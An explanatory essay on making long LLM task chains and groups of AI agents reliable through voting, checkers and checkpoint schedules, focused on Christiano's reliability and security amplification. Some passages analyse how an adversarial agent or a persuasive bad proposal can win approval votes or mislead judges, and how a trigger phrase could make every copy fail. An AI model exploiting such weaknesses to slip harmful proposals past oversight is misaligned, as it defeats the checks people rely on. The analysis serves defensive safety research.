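The Towers of Hanoi suits voting because the model's errors are rare and mostly scattered. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this with a different experiment, where models wrote out many moves of a 10-disk puzzle in one reply. The researchers gave the models an explicit algorithm and labelled the disks in random order so that they could not recite a memorised solution. The failures were consistent with an accumulation of small random errors.

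Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested the same voting rule on a less regular puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which a row of red checkers and a row of blue checkers must swap places by sliding or jumping into a single empty space. With n checkers of each colour, the shortest solution takes (n+1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt contained the strategy, each call produced one move and the next position, and an answer won once it led by three votes. They compared this with their own method, LEAD, which has the model look several moves ahead when its replies differ. Each cell below gives the success rate with plain voting, then with LEAD.

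| Checkers of each colour | Moves | o4-mini | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% / 100% | – | – |
| 12 | 168 | 16% / 56% | – | – |
| 13 | 195 | 0% / 76% | 20% / 100% | – |
| 14 | 224 | – | 100% / 100% | 100% / 84% |
| 15 | 255 | – | 0% / 100% | 94% / 96% |
| 16 | 288 | – | 96% / 100% | 0% / 60% |
| 17 | 323 | – | 0% / 80% | – |

Plain voting worked for a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi but failed on other puzzles with a few hundred moves. GPT-5.2 solved one puzzle almost every time with 16 checkers and never with 15, so length alone cannot explain the failures. Pushkin and Abbé found that most steps had almost no errors, but a few had error rates above 50%. Voting usually fails on a puzzle that contains one of these steps and usually succeeds on a longer puzzle without one. In the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step with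 up to 12 disks.

The formula for the lead rule shows why more votes can't help when the wrong replies agree. If a model gets a particular step right 40% of the time, a lead of three gives the right answer 23% of the time. A lead of six reduces that to 8%, because a longer vote is more likely to settle on the model's most common answer. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern on METR's tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that carry out long tasks, also describes outcomes as tending to be either fine or catastrophically derailed.

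Most of the errors on the hard steps came from copying long rows of identical letters. For example, when a move added a red checker to a block of red checkers, o4-mini often wrote one letter too few. This problem doesn't arise in the Towers of Hanoi because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help too, but they left that for later work.

Pushkin and Abbé also doubt that MAKER's filter for suspicious replies would catch such consistent errors. Their doubt seems too strong for this particular error. MAKER's filter rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. A similar filter that counted the checkers would reject a row with one missing, and the right answer could then win even if most of the original replies were wrong. Pushkin and Abbé tested voting without such a filter, so their results show the limits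 of voting alone more clearly than those of MAKER.

LEAD first samples several single-move replies and accepts their answer if they are unanimous. If they disagree, it prompts the model for the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts the move already made, then counts votes for the disputed move until one answer leads by three. Starting earlier can improve accuracy greatly. On its hardest step with 15 checkers, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started at that step, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

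The method uses many tokens. With 13 checkers, o4-mini used about 0.46 million tokens per solution with one reply per move, 1.5 million with voting and 7 million with LEAD. Unanimous replies can also be wrong. With 17 checkers, GPT-5.2's replies agreed on wrong answers so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to use 70 initial votes per move, which raised the total to 43.5 million tokens, about 21 times as many as plain voting used.

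### What a checker saves

Unlike another vote, a check on each answer can reject one that most copies support. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes the related point that when agents revise their own work without feedback that separates right from wrong, repetition can reinforce a mistaken diagnosis.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, worked out how much such feedback is worth. They consider a chain of n steps in which an undetected error spoils everything after it. Let γ be the difference between the probability of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong answer at any step. If each step has at most A possible wrong answers, it is enough to take the most common answer among

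(2/γ²) ln(An/δ)

samples per step to keep the whole chain's failure probability below δ. The proof bounds the chance that any one wrong answer gets at least as many votes as the right one, then adds up these chances over all the wrong answers and all the steps.

Zhao and colleagues also proved that sampling alone cannot remove the logarithm. Their proof uses a path through a tree that forks in two at every node. A call names the right branch with probability ½ + γ/2 and the wrong branch otherwise. After a wrong turn, the calls behave exactly as before, so nothing later reveals the mistake. With an average of a samples at a node, any method of choosing a branch errs with probability at least ¼e^(−3γ²a), provided that γ is at most one half. The errors over the whole path have to add up to less than about 2δ, so a has to grow with ln(n/δ). The result is a minimum of

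(n/4γ²) ln(n/8δ)

calls on average, for δ up to one quarter. The bound applies even if the system decides how many samples to take as the votes come in, but not if it can return to an earlier step.

In a million-step chain like the 20-disk puzzle, if each reply is right 55% of the time and there is only one possible wrong answer, γ is 0.1. The bound then implies that keeping the failure rate below 5% takes at least 370 calls per step. MAKER's rule would need a lead of 84 and about 840 calls per step, so even the best possible voting rule could not reduce the number of calls by much more than half.

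A perfect checker removes the logarithmic growth in calls per step. The system samples a reply, checks it, and tries again until the checker accepts. If replies are wrong with probability ε, this takes 1/(1−ε) attempts per step on average, however long the chain is. The table compares voting and checking for a 20-disk puzzle with at least a 95% chance of success, again assuming that all wrong replies agree.

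| Chance that a reply is right | Calls per step with voting | Calls per step with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.1 | 1.01 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1 |
| 55% | 840 | 1.8 |
| 40% | voting fails | 2.5 |

Each call in the last column also needs a check. The gain from checking is very large unless replies are nearly always right, in which case it is modest. With a perfect checker, the copies only have to produce the right answer sometimes, so a step that most copies get wrong needs a few more attempts but does not stop the chain.

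Real checkers make two kinds of mistake. Suppose that a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability r. If the system accepts an answer only after t independent checks have all passed it, the odds that an accepted answer is wrong are

(ε/(1−ε)) × (a/(1−r))^t.

The number of checks therefore has to grow with the logarithm of the chain's length. Each extra check is also another chance to reject a right answer.

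In the same million-step chain, where replies are right 99% of the time, a checker that passes 1% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones has to examine each answer three times. Each step then takes about 1.2 calls and 3.5 checks. If a check uses as much compute as a call, voting uses slightly less compute than checking. A checker that passes 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones needs about 3.9 calls and 23 checks per step.

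Repeated checks may also make the same mistake. If 1% of wrong answers pass the check every time, about one step in 10,000 goes wrong no matter how many checks there are, and a million-step chain almost certainly fails. Zhao and colleagues allow for this by letting the chance of acceptance vary from answer to answer, so the error rate may not keep falling exponentially as checks are added.

### How often to check

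Checking every step is wasteful if errors are rare. The system can instead check after every d steps and return to the last checkpoint if it finds an error. A perfect check that costs c times as much as a call gives an average total cost, measured in calls, of

(n/d)(d + c)(1−ε)^(−d).

Frequent checks cost more in themselves, but infrequent checks make each error more expensive because the system has to redo a longer stretch of work. The best interval is

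d* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln(1−ε).

When errors are rare and a check takes little computation relative to the time between errors, the best number of steps between checks is close to √(c/ε), where c is the computation per check, measured in calls, and ε is the error rate per step. With a 1% error rate and a check that takes as much computation as a call, checking every 9 or 10 steps uses the equivalent of 1.22 calls per step in total. Checking every step uses 2.02, and checking every 100 steps uses 2.76. Engineers have used a similar square-root rule, J. W. Young's, to decide how often a computer should save its work. The formula assumes that checking a long segment takes no more computation than checking a short one. If the computation is proportional to the segment's length, it is best to check every step.

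The two kinds of check also work well together. Zhao and colleagues give an example with a 5% error rate, an imperfect check on single steps, and a perfect but more compute-intensive check on segments. Over 1,020 steps, the best schedule with only segment checks uses 1.81 calls per step, and using only single-step checks takes 1.63. Combining one single-step check at every step with a segment check every 51 steps takes 1.41.

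### Tests on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested parts of the theory on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort. In each test, they fixed their predictions using one set of problems and measured the results on another.

One test used chains of 16 competition mathematics problems in which each answer became part of the next problem. GPT-6 Astra solved every problem in all 70 chains when each problem had a separate call, the prompt contained only the problem and any earlier answer it needed, and a model checked each result. When it received a whole chain in one call, it solved every problem in 64 of the 70 chains. For a model this capable and chains of this length, splitting the work into steps improved reliability only slightly and more than doubled the number of input tokens, from 1,311 to 3,217.

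The tests of checking intervals used chains of 16 arithmetic steps. At each step the model multiplied a number of up to 16 digits by a constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits. It made an error on 4.9% of steps. At that rate, 45% of unchecked chains should succeed, and 51 out of 100 did. Zhao and colleagues then used a program as a perfect checker and counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. The best of the intervals they tried were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as predicted.

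They also used a rule to choose in advance among several methods, including voting, checking single steps and returning to checkpoints, aiming to keep failures below 10%. The rule selected checking every four steps. That policy failed on 1 of 100 new chains and used 25.2 calls per chain, exactly the predicted number. It used the fewest calls of the policies that met the target.

Checking was unusually easy because the task was arithmetic. Ordinary code combined the constants of each segment into a single formula, and the cost figures don't include that work. The same code could have computed the final answer without the model. The result supports the rule for choosing an interval when a good check is available, but it gives little indication of how often good checks will be available.

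The model's errors did not fit the simple assumptions behind the sampling bound, because the error rate varied sharply from one number to another and a single average rate described the repeated samples poorly. A vote among 15 replies per step still got all 96 steps right across six chains, but six chains are too few to show how common the hard cases are. When checking answers, the model accepted its own natural errors at a different rate from errors that the researchers had planted, so a test with planted errors may misestimate how many real ones a checker will miss.

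## What reliability amplification asks for, and the three-agent scheme

In the puzzles above, each step has one right move, and a program can check whether the model chose it. Christiano wanted to improve agents whose work can't be checked this way, so he defined the problem in terms of whether an agent is benign rather than whether its answers are correct.

His definition uses policies, which give an agent's response, or the probability of each possible response, to any sequence of observations. Because producing an agent involves chance, the designer starts with a distribution A over policies and draws agents from it. A is ε-close to benign if it lies within total variation distance ε of some distribution over only benign policies. The task is to take an A for which ε is much less than 1 and build from it a distribution A⁺ that is δ-close to a benign distribution of similar capability,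 with δ much smaller than ε.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a list of separate outcomes, it is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. Suppose A contains two benign policies, P and Q, and a third policy, R, that is not benign.

| Policy | Probability in A | Probability in a benign distribution | Difference |
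|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Q | 39% | 40% | 1 point |
| R | 1% | 0% | 1 point |

The differences add up to 2 percentage points, so the distance is 1%. A benign distribution that gave P and Q a probability of 50% each would be 11% away, but the definition only requires that one benign distribution be close. The distance to the nearest benign distribution always equals the total probability that A gives to policies that are not benign. It can't be smaller, because a benign distribution gives those policies zero probability.

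This is why Christiano could describe A as a simple mixture, in which the designer gets an aligned agent with probability 1−ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. The bad agents need not all be adversaries, but the worst case is that they are.

The distance also limits how much risk bad agents can add. If the benign agents would ruin a project through incompetence 2% of the time, an agent drawn from A will ruin it at most 3% of the time. With n agents drawn independently, the limit on the added risk grows to about nε. Christiano wanted to counteract this accumulation of errors.

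The condition on capability rules out a trivial solution: an agent that always returns a blank page, which is benign. The designer may use any number of copies of the original agent and any other available tools, but the combined system must respond within a time limit, such as a day. Agents that spend part of the day criticising each other's plans have less time to work on their own plans. Christiano was not sure that a group could make up for this loss.

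### An approval vote among three agents

Christiano began with a system that makes a single decision. It draws three agents independently from A and lets them talk for a while. Each agent then proposes an action, and after that says which of the proposals it approves of. The system picks at random from the proposals with the most approvals. Christiano thought this was the natural way to amplify reliability and wrote that he did not know what else to try if every variant failed.

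When ε is 1%, all three agents are benign 97% of the time, and any proposal they choose is then acceptable. Two or three are bad about 0.03% of the time. The scheme has no defence then, because the bad agents are a majority and can vote for each other's proposals.

The remaining case, in which exactly one agent is bad, has a probability of 3ε(1−ε)², or 2.9%. Let q be the probability that the bad agent's proposal wins. If two or more bad agents always get their way, the chance of a bad decision is

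3ε(1−ε)²q + 3ε²(1−ε) + ε³,

which is 3εq plus terms of order ε² and smaller. The result depends mostly on q. Choosing at random among the three proposals makes q one third, so 3εq is just ε and the group is no more reliable than a single agent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the proposal in his *Alignment Newsletter*, stated the condition for improvement in terms of the benign agents: their proposals have to win more than two thirds of the time. If q is 0.1, a failure probability of 1% falls to 0.32%. If q is zero, it falls to 0.03%, as in triple modular redundancy.

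In redundant computing, q is zero because the bits match. Two benign agents may propose different good actions, though, so voting can help only if each can recognise the other's proposal as acceptable.

Christiano's code for ALBA, in the repository *alba*, includes this vote. It specifies the procedure but gives no evidence that it works. In the repository, Christiano calls the system theoretical and says he runs it with mocked-up AI capabilities to be precise about how it would operate. He also warns of "deal-breaking problems" that would leave it unaligned if someone used it with powerful AI. The repository's documentation describes amplification but doesn't mention the vote.

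### How well the agents have to judge

Christiano hoped that benign agents could recognise each other, or good actions, better than chance. He argued that any non-negligible advantage would reduce error by a non-negligible amount. This is true if the advantage means the bad proposal wins less than a third of the time. But a small advantage in each agent's own judgement does not guarantee that result under approval voting.

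A simple model shows the difference. Suppose that one agent is bad and approves only its own proposal. Each benign agent approves its own proposal and whichever of the other two looks better, and it picks the benign one with probability s. There are three possible outcomes:

- Both benign agents judge correctly, with probability s². Each benign proposal has two approvals, the bad one has one, and the bad proposal loses.
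- One judges correctly and the other doesn't, with probability 2s(1−s). The bad proposal ties with a benign one and wins half the time.
- Both judge wrongly, with probability (1−s)². The bad proposal has three approvals and wins.

Adding these up gives q = s(1−s) + (1−s)² = 1−s. The vote therefore helps only if each benign agent judges correctly more than two thirds of the time. If the benign agents guess, q is one half and the group fails 1.5 times as often as a single agent. The bad agent has an advantage because two other agents can approve its proposal, while only one other agent can approve a benign proposal.

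Benign agents that are too generous do even worse. If they approve everything, the bad proposal gets three approvals and each benign proposal gets two, so the bad one always wins and the failure probability roughly triples. Unsure benign agents would do better to approve only their own proposals, since the resulting three-way tie leaves the failure probability about where it started.

Under a different rule, any advantage in judgement helps. One of the three agents, picked at random, chooses between the other two agents' proposals. If the bad agent is the judge, which happens a third of the time, both proposals are benign. Otherwise the judge is benign and chooses the bad proposal with probability 1−s. So q = ⅔(1−s), which is below one third whenever s is above one half. Agents that judge correctly 55% of the time reduce the failure probability by about a tenth under this rule, but increase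 it by about a third under the approval vote. Christiano's claim therefore holds for some ways of combining three agents, though not for every plausible way of casting approval votes.

Under either rule, s has to describe the agents' judgement after the discussion, when the bad agent has already argued for its own proposal. A much more capable bad agent could reduce s to below one half.

### What repetition gives

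Three groups of three can act as the agents in another vote, each proposing what it chose. The table assumes that the initial agents fail 1% of the time and that q stays the same in every round.

| Chance that a lone bad proposal wins (q) | 3 agents | 9 agents | 27 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 3 in 10 million | 2 in 10^13 |
| 0.01 | 0.06% | 0.002% | 6 in 10 million |
| 0.1 | 0.32% | 0.10% | 0.03% |
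| 0.2 | 0.62% | 0.38% | 0.23% |
| 1/3 | 1.01% | 1.02% | 1.03% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 2.2% | 3.4% |

In the first row, where q is zero, each round roughly squares the failure probability, as in redundant computing. For any other q below one third, each round eventually multiplies the failure probability by about 3q. Making failures a thousand times rarer therefore takes 9 agents if q is zero, but 729 if q is 0.1 and nearly 5 million if q is 0.2.

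These figures also assume that a bad proposal is no more convincing in the second round than in the first, which is doubtful. A bad proposal reaches the second round only by winning a vote, usually against two benign agents, so the bad proposals that survive will tend to be the persuasive ones.

Suppose that nine in ten bad proposals are obvious and never win against two benign agents, while the tenth is persuasive and always wins. In the first round q is 0.1, and the failure probability falls from 1% to 0.32%. Nearly all the remaining failures come from persuasive proposals, so in the second round q is close to 1 and the failure probability rises to about 0.97%. A third round raises it to 2.9%. Measuring q in one round therefore does not show whether further rounds will reduce failures. The designer would need to measure it again on the remaining failures, which are harder to find as they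 become rarer.

### Failures that depend on the input

The calculations so far assume that ε, the chance of drawing a bad agent, is the same for every decision. When the Alignment Forum republished the proposal in early 2019, Shah objected in a comment that the scheme seemed to require a small probability of failure on every input. He wrote that voting makes failure even more likely on questions where an agent is already very likely to fail.

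The arithmetic in the table below supports his claim. In every case, a single agent has an average failure rate of 1%, but the failures fall on different inputs. The figures assume that benign agents recognise each other perfectly, so a group fails only when most of its agents are bad.

| How one agent fails | 1 agent | 3 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time on every input | 1% | 0.03% | 3 in 10 million |
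| 60% of the time on one input in 60 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.19% |
| Every time on one input in 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The designer therefore needs to know how the failures are distributed over inputs, including inputs that an adversary might choose on purpose.

Christiano agreed that the assumption was necessary, and replied that his definition requires a benign policy to be benign on all inputs. An agent that reliably fails on one input in a billion is therefore not benign, and a distribution made up of such agents is as far from benign as a distribution can be. Under this definition, such agents are outside the scope of reliability amplification and are left to what he called security amplification.

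Six days after reliability amplification, Christiano proposed security amplification, which makes bad inputs harder to find. He preferred to measure how hard it is to find a bad input rather than the chance that a random input is bad, because someone may be searching for one. If the search is exponentially hard, nobody will find one in practice.

One of his examples was an agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". If three copies read the phrase, all three fail, so voting among them cannot help. He suggested meta-execution, which divides the input among many copies so that each reads only a small piece and passes on an abstract description of it. The copies would also make some choices at random, so that an attacker could not predict the exact words any copy would read. Christiano later added that meta-execution alone cannot work, though he still thought the basic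 approach plausible.

Capability amplification can reduce vulnerabilities too, if the stronger system discovers a weakness and guards against it. But Christiano wanted a method that could protect an agent without first identifying its weaknesses, partly because the attacker might be smarter than the agent. He expected the same mechanism to provide both capability and security, and thought reliability probably needed a completely different one. A capability amplification method that never reduced reliability would make reliability amplification unnecessary, but he considered such a method strictly harder to design, so he split the problem in two.

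### Where random failures could come from

Christiano's answer settled what the definition covers but left the second half of the objection open. Shah had suggested that the failures might be lapses in corrigibility, meaning an agent's willingness to let people oversee and correct it. He thought of corrigibility as a property of the agent's motivation that doesn't depend on the particular input, but he could not see why it would fail at random, with equal probability on all inputs. He wrote that the first agent might handle inputs so small that it is always corrigible, but then its failure probability would be zero and there would be nothing to amplify. In his newsletter a week later, Shah said security amplification confused him in the same way.

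One answer to the objection is that a failure can depend on the input without being shared by the copies. If a thousand agents each fail on a different one of a thousand questions, none is benign by Christiano's definition, yet only one in a thousand fails on any given question. If benign agents recognise each other, a group of three drawn at random fails on about 3 questions in a million. A single vote requires that, for every input, only a small fraction of the agents fail. Christiano's definition guarantees this but is stricter than necessary.

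Random failures of this kind could arise because a language model usually picks each word partly by chance, and an unlucky choice early on might lead it into a line of reasoning that most runs would not follow. Chance also affects the wording of the questions that copies working together write for each other. Shah describes a defence that uses this randomness, in which an agent writes many versions of a subquestion and chooses one at random. If one wording in a hundred triggers a failure, an attack that always worked now works 1% of the time. Copies that choose their wordings independently will rarely pick the bad one together, so a vote can reduce the remaining 1%.

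Christiano explained similarly how the two methods fit together. In a long computation, a dangerous phrase may eventually turn up by accident even if no attacker can force it to appear. He hoped that reliability amplification could push the probability back towards zero, as long as the phrase remains unlikely at each point. On this account, security amplification comes first. It turns a certain failure on a few inputs into an unlikely failure on any input, which voting can correct.

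Chance can also enter through training, since two runs that start from different random numbers can produce agents with different flaws. Suppose that 99 runs in 100 produce a benign agent. The overall distribution is then ε-close to benign with ε at 1%, but three copies from a single run are either all benign or all bad, so voting among them doesn't help. To benefit from voting, the designer would have to train three agents separately, which takes about three times as much training, and hope that their flaws differed.

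This bears on another question in Shah's comment, whether reliability amplification would still be needed if techniques for improving an agent's worst-case behaviour worked perfectly. These techniques aim to make an agent behave acceptably on every input, for example by searching for inputs that make it misbehave and training it on them. If they always succeeded, ε would be zero and the vote would have nothing to correct. If they succeeded only in most training runs, some chance of a bad agent would remain, and a vote could reduce it only if the agents were trained separately rather than copied from one agent.

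The experiments on language models support the objection more than they support the simple mixture, since many failures in the checkers puzzles and in METR's tests clustered on particular steps or tasks. Those were errors of competence, however, and failures to be benign may or may not cluster on particular inputs in the same way. How much of the problem voting can address depends on whether they do.

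## Agreement when there are many acceptable answers

Christiano gave an example in which voting cannot help. A question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy of an agent picks one of the hundred at random, so a single copy fails 1% of the time. Three copies give three different answers 97% of the time, so there is usually no majority. When two copies match, they match on the bad answer 1% of the time, because it is as likely to come up twice as any other. Adding copies makes matches more common, but any rule that depends only on which answers match treats all hundred alike and therefore still picks the bad one 1% of the time.

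Counting matching answers can even make a bad result more likely, because the most common answer can be bad even when nearly every copy gives a good one. Suppose that 1,000 good answers share the 99% equally and the bad answer keeps its 1%. The bad answer is then ten times as common as any particular good one. When two copies match, they match on the bad answer 9% of the time, and a vote among 2,000 copies picks it more than 99% of the time.

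The copies therefore need some ability besides producing answers. They might be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, or those with good answers might be able to agree on one. Christiano concluded that without such an ability, no scheme can bring the failure rate in his example below 1%. If two good copies could always agree on a good answer, three copies would fail only 0.03% of the time, as in a computer.

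### Counting similar answers as the same

A single correct value can be written in different forms, such as 1/√3 and √3/3. *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that voting systems for mathematics commonly use a symbolic checker to recognise such pairs as equal. Free text needs a looser comparison. A common method turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how close the embeddings are. In the version that *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) describes, the first answer starts a group and every other answer that is similar enough joins it. The first answer left over starts the next group, and so on until every answer has a group. The system can then vote by comparing group sizes. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) instead adds up the model's confidence in the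 answers in each group.

In the 99-to-1 example, the failure rate depends on how the answers are grouped. If all the good answers are in one group and the bad one is not, three copies fail 0.03% of the time. If the good answers form nine groups of eleven, three copies still fail 0.90% of the time, because two good answers usually belong to different groups. If the bad answer is in a group with good ones, the vote cannot remove it. Two plans that differ only in one harmful step may well have similar embeddings.

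In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) sampled eight answers from a language model, put them all in one prompt, and asked the model to pick the most consistent one. On school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM 2-L reached 90.2% accuracy this way, compared with 90.4% for an ordinary vote on the final numbers and 82.9% for an answer picked at random. The method also worked where an ordinary vote was impossible. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the share of truthful answers from 62.9% with a random pick to 67.7%.

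It is less clear that agreement produced these gains. On summaries of government reports, choosing the most consistent summary raised a score for word overlap with an expert's summary from 38.5 to 40.2, while asking for the most detailed one raised it to 42.4. The score may simply reward detail, but the result suggests that judging quality directly can work better than relying on agreement.

Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, test this more directly. They trained a few extra tokens that summarise each answer, then chose the answer whose summary was closest to the others. With ten answers per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their method picked a member of the largest agreeing group on 93% of the TruthfulQA questions, compared with 81% for Chen and colleagues' method. Yet the answers it chose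 were no more truthful (43.5% were truthful, compared with 44.2% for the older method). Oh and Lee suggest this is because the older method sometimes rejects the majority in favour of a more accurate answer.

The gains can also disappear. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) reports that every selection method it compared on open-ended text did about as well as taking a single sample. Selection can help only if the samples differ enough for the choice to matter.

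### Judging instead of matching

In the 99-to-1 example, good answers are easy to produce but hard to recognise. Three copies will include at least one good answer unless all three are bad, which happens one time in a million. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026) base their method on this distinction in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*. Repetition makes a correct answer likely to appear, and a separate judge has to identify it.

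Judges can choose among answers that don't match. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), each agent reads a numbered list of the proposed solutions and replies with the number of the best one. *Multi-winner Approval Voting Goes Epistemic* (Allouche, Lang and Yger, 2022) shows how to weigh approval votes when several options may be correct. In one example, ten voters each approve a correct option 70% of the time and an incorrect one 40% of the time. Each approval multiplies the odds that an option is correct by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.3/0.6, or one half. If the odds start even, six approvals out of ten bring them to 1.8 to 1 in favour, while five bring them to about 2 to 1 against. Several options can end up with odds in their favour, and a group that has to act can take the one with the highest odds.

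Aksu's *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule for checks that differ in quality. If a check passes good answers with probability β and bad ones with probability α, its likelihood ratio is β/α. Each independent check that an answer passes multiplies the odds that it is good by this ratio. The formula for repeated checks in long chains relied on the same multiplication.

Christiano's example starts with odds of 99 to 1 that an answer is good. If a judge approves good answers 90% of the time and bad ones 30% of the time, each independent approval triples those odds. One approval raises them to 297 to 1, and three raise them to 2,673 to 1, a failure rate of about 0.04%. A check that passes good and bad answers equally often leaves the odds unchanged.

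Requiring every judge to approve also discards good answers. Suppose each judge is right 75% of the time about any answer, independently of the others. Requiring approval from all nine judges multiplies the odds that an approved answer is good by nearly 20,000, but only 7.5% of good answers get through. Requiring a majority of the nine multiplies the odds by 19 and passes 95% of good answers. Rautenberg and Schippkus tested panels of judges with this accuracy on simple tasks that required a model to extract a word from a text, and the failure rates matched their formulas. But they built the judges by flipping correct verdicts at random a quarter of the time, which made the errors independent, so the experiment can't show how real judges behave.

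A single misleading judge can cancel the evidence from several good ones. Suppose three judges have approved an answer, and the odds that it is good are 2,673 to 1. The fourth judge is persuaded by the bad answer's reasoning, so it approves a bad answer 90% of the time and a good one only one time in 30. Its approval divides the odds by 27, which returns them to 99 to 1. The danger arises when the designer wrongly trusts such a judge, since, as Aksu points out, a designer who knew that the judge was misleading could reverse its verdicts and learn just as much from them.

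Persuasive bad answers weaken repeated checks much as they weaken repeated votes. The next table compares independent errors with a case where one bad answer in ten is so persuasive that every judge approves it. In both columns, a single judge approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones overall.

| Approvals | Odds if errors are independent | Odds if one bad answer in ten always passes |
|---|---|---|
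| 1 | 297 to 1 | 297 to 1 |
| 2 | 891 to 1 | 555 to 1 |
| 3 | 2,673 to 1 | 657 to 1 |
| 5 | 24,057 to 1 | 582 to 1 |
| 10 | 5.8 million to 1 | 345 to 1 |

After three approvals, further checks make the surviving answers worse on average. The first three checks have already removed nearly all of the unpersuasive bad answers, while each new check still rejects a tenth of the good ones.

### Does discussion help?

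Christiano's scheme has the agents talk before they propose and vote. Discussion could help good agents converge on an answer, and it could improve their judgement by exposing flaws in bad proposals. Many experiments have tested discussion between language models, but they often compare a group that talks and then votes with a single model. That comparison can't separate the benefit of discussion from the benefit of voting.

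*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of voting from that of discussion by having the same five agents vote before any discussion and again after several rounds of it. In each round, every agent saw the others' latest answers and could revise its own. The tests covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, two kinds of common-sense question, and judgements about which of two replies people would prefer. The figures below are averages over all seven.

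| Method | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Much of Qwen's decline comes from arithmetic, where two rounds of discussion reduced accuracy from 99% with a plain vote to 76%. On the other six tests, accuracy averaged 73.2% with plain voting and 73.4% with two rounds of discussion. Llama did about 2.5 points worse with discussion even excluding arithmetic. Choi and colleagues also tried arrangements in which each agent saw only some of the others or a central agent combined their answers, and neither reliably beat plain voting. Discussion did slightly better on a few tests, including medicine.

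To explain these results, they modelled each agent as keeping a tally for every possible answer. In each round, the agent adds one to an answer's tally for each colleague who gave it, then picks an answer at random with probability proportional to its tally. An agent with a tally of six for the right answer and four for a wrong one is right 60% of the time. If its colleagues have the same tallies, 60% of the answers it adds will be right on average, so the right answer's expected share of the total stays at 60%. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. This is consistent with the measured accuracy of individual agents, which stayed roughly flat from round to round.

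Discussion can make a majority vote less accurate even when each agent's accuracy stays the same, because the agents' answers are no longer independent. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If they talk until they all give the same answer, and each is still right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time.

The tally model partly assumes its conclusion, because its agents count each other's answers and ignore the reasons given for them. If agents could recognise good reasons, right answers would become more common on average. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares this model with a rival one by Hu and colleagues, in which agents use each other's replies as evidence about a hidden concept behind the question, and discussion can beat a majority vote under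 some conditions. Which model applies depends on how well agents use what they read.

Choi and colleagues estimated how much perfect recognition of right answers would help by using the answer key to lock in any right answer an agent gave. Qwen's average rose to 82.9% after five rounds, six points above plain voting. Without the answer key, they tried favouring answers that most agents already held. This improved on ordinary discussion, but the best average was 76.3%, slightly below plain voting.

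Other experiments have found little benefit in showing agents each other's reasoning. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 39.3% of hard arithmetic problems after debate and 41.0% when each agent revised its answer alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reading other agents' reasoning was no more useful than reading irrelevant text. Mixing different models doesn't necessarily help either. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that mixed teams of small models did better by voting than by debating, and that giving more accurate models more weight in the vote increased the advantage. The overall evidence is more mixed. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) notes that, when both methods get the same computing budget, discussion does better at some budgets and independent sampling at others.

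*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the experiment closest to Christiano's situation. It used groups of three agents running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, gave some of the agents false information, and compared discussion with a vote among separately sampled answers. Accuracy on 114 questions of moral judgement was as follows.

| Agents given misinformation | Vote after discussion | Vote without discussion |
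|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 89.5% |
| One of three | 80.7% | 87.7% |
| Two of three | 56.1% | 35.1% |
| All three | 43.3% | 32.2% |

During discussion, a single misled agent could make the others' answers worse, though a single well-informed agent could also improve them. The harm matters more for reliability amplification, because groups with one bad agent are far more common than groups with two or three. The misled agents were not trying to deceive anyone, so their influence might be easier to resist than a deliberate liar's. On complex factual questions, the study found no clear difference between the two methods.

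Most of these tests have one right answer, so they provide little evidence on whether discussion can help agents recognise good proposals that differ from their own. Choi and colleagues also tested agents on summarising newspaper articles, and scores barely changed from round to round. But they reported the best agent's score in each round rather than holding a vote, so that test doesn't answer the question either. The models were also fairly small, and more capable ones may make better use of each other's arguments.

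### Arguments that nobody can refute

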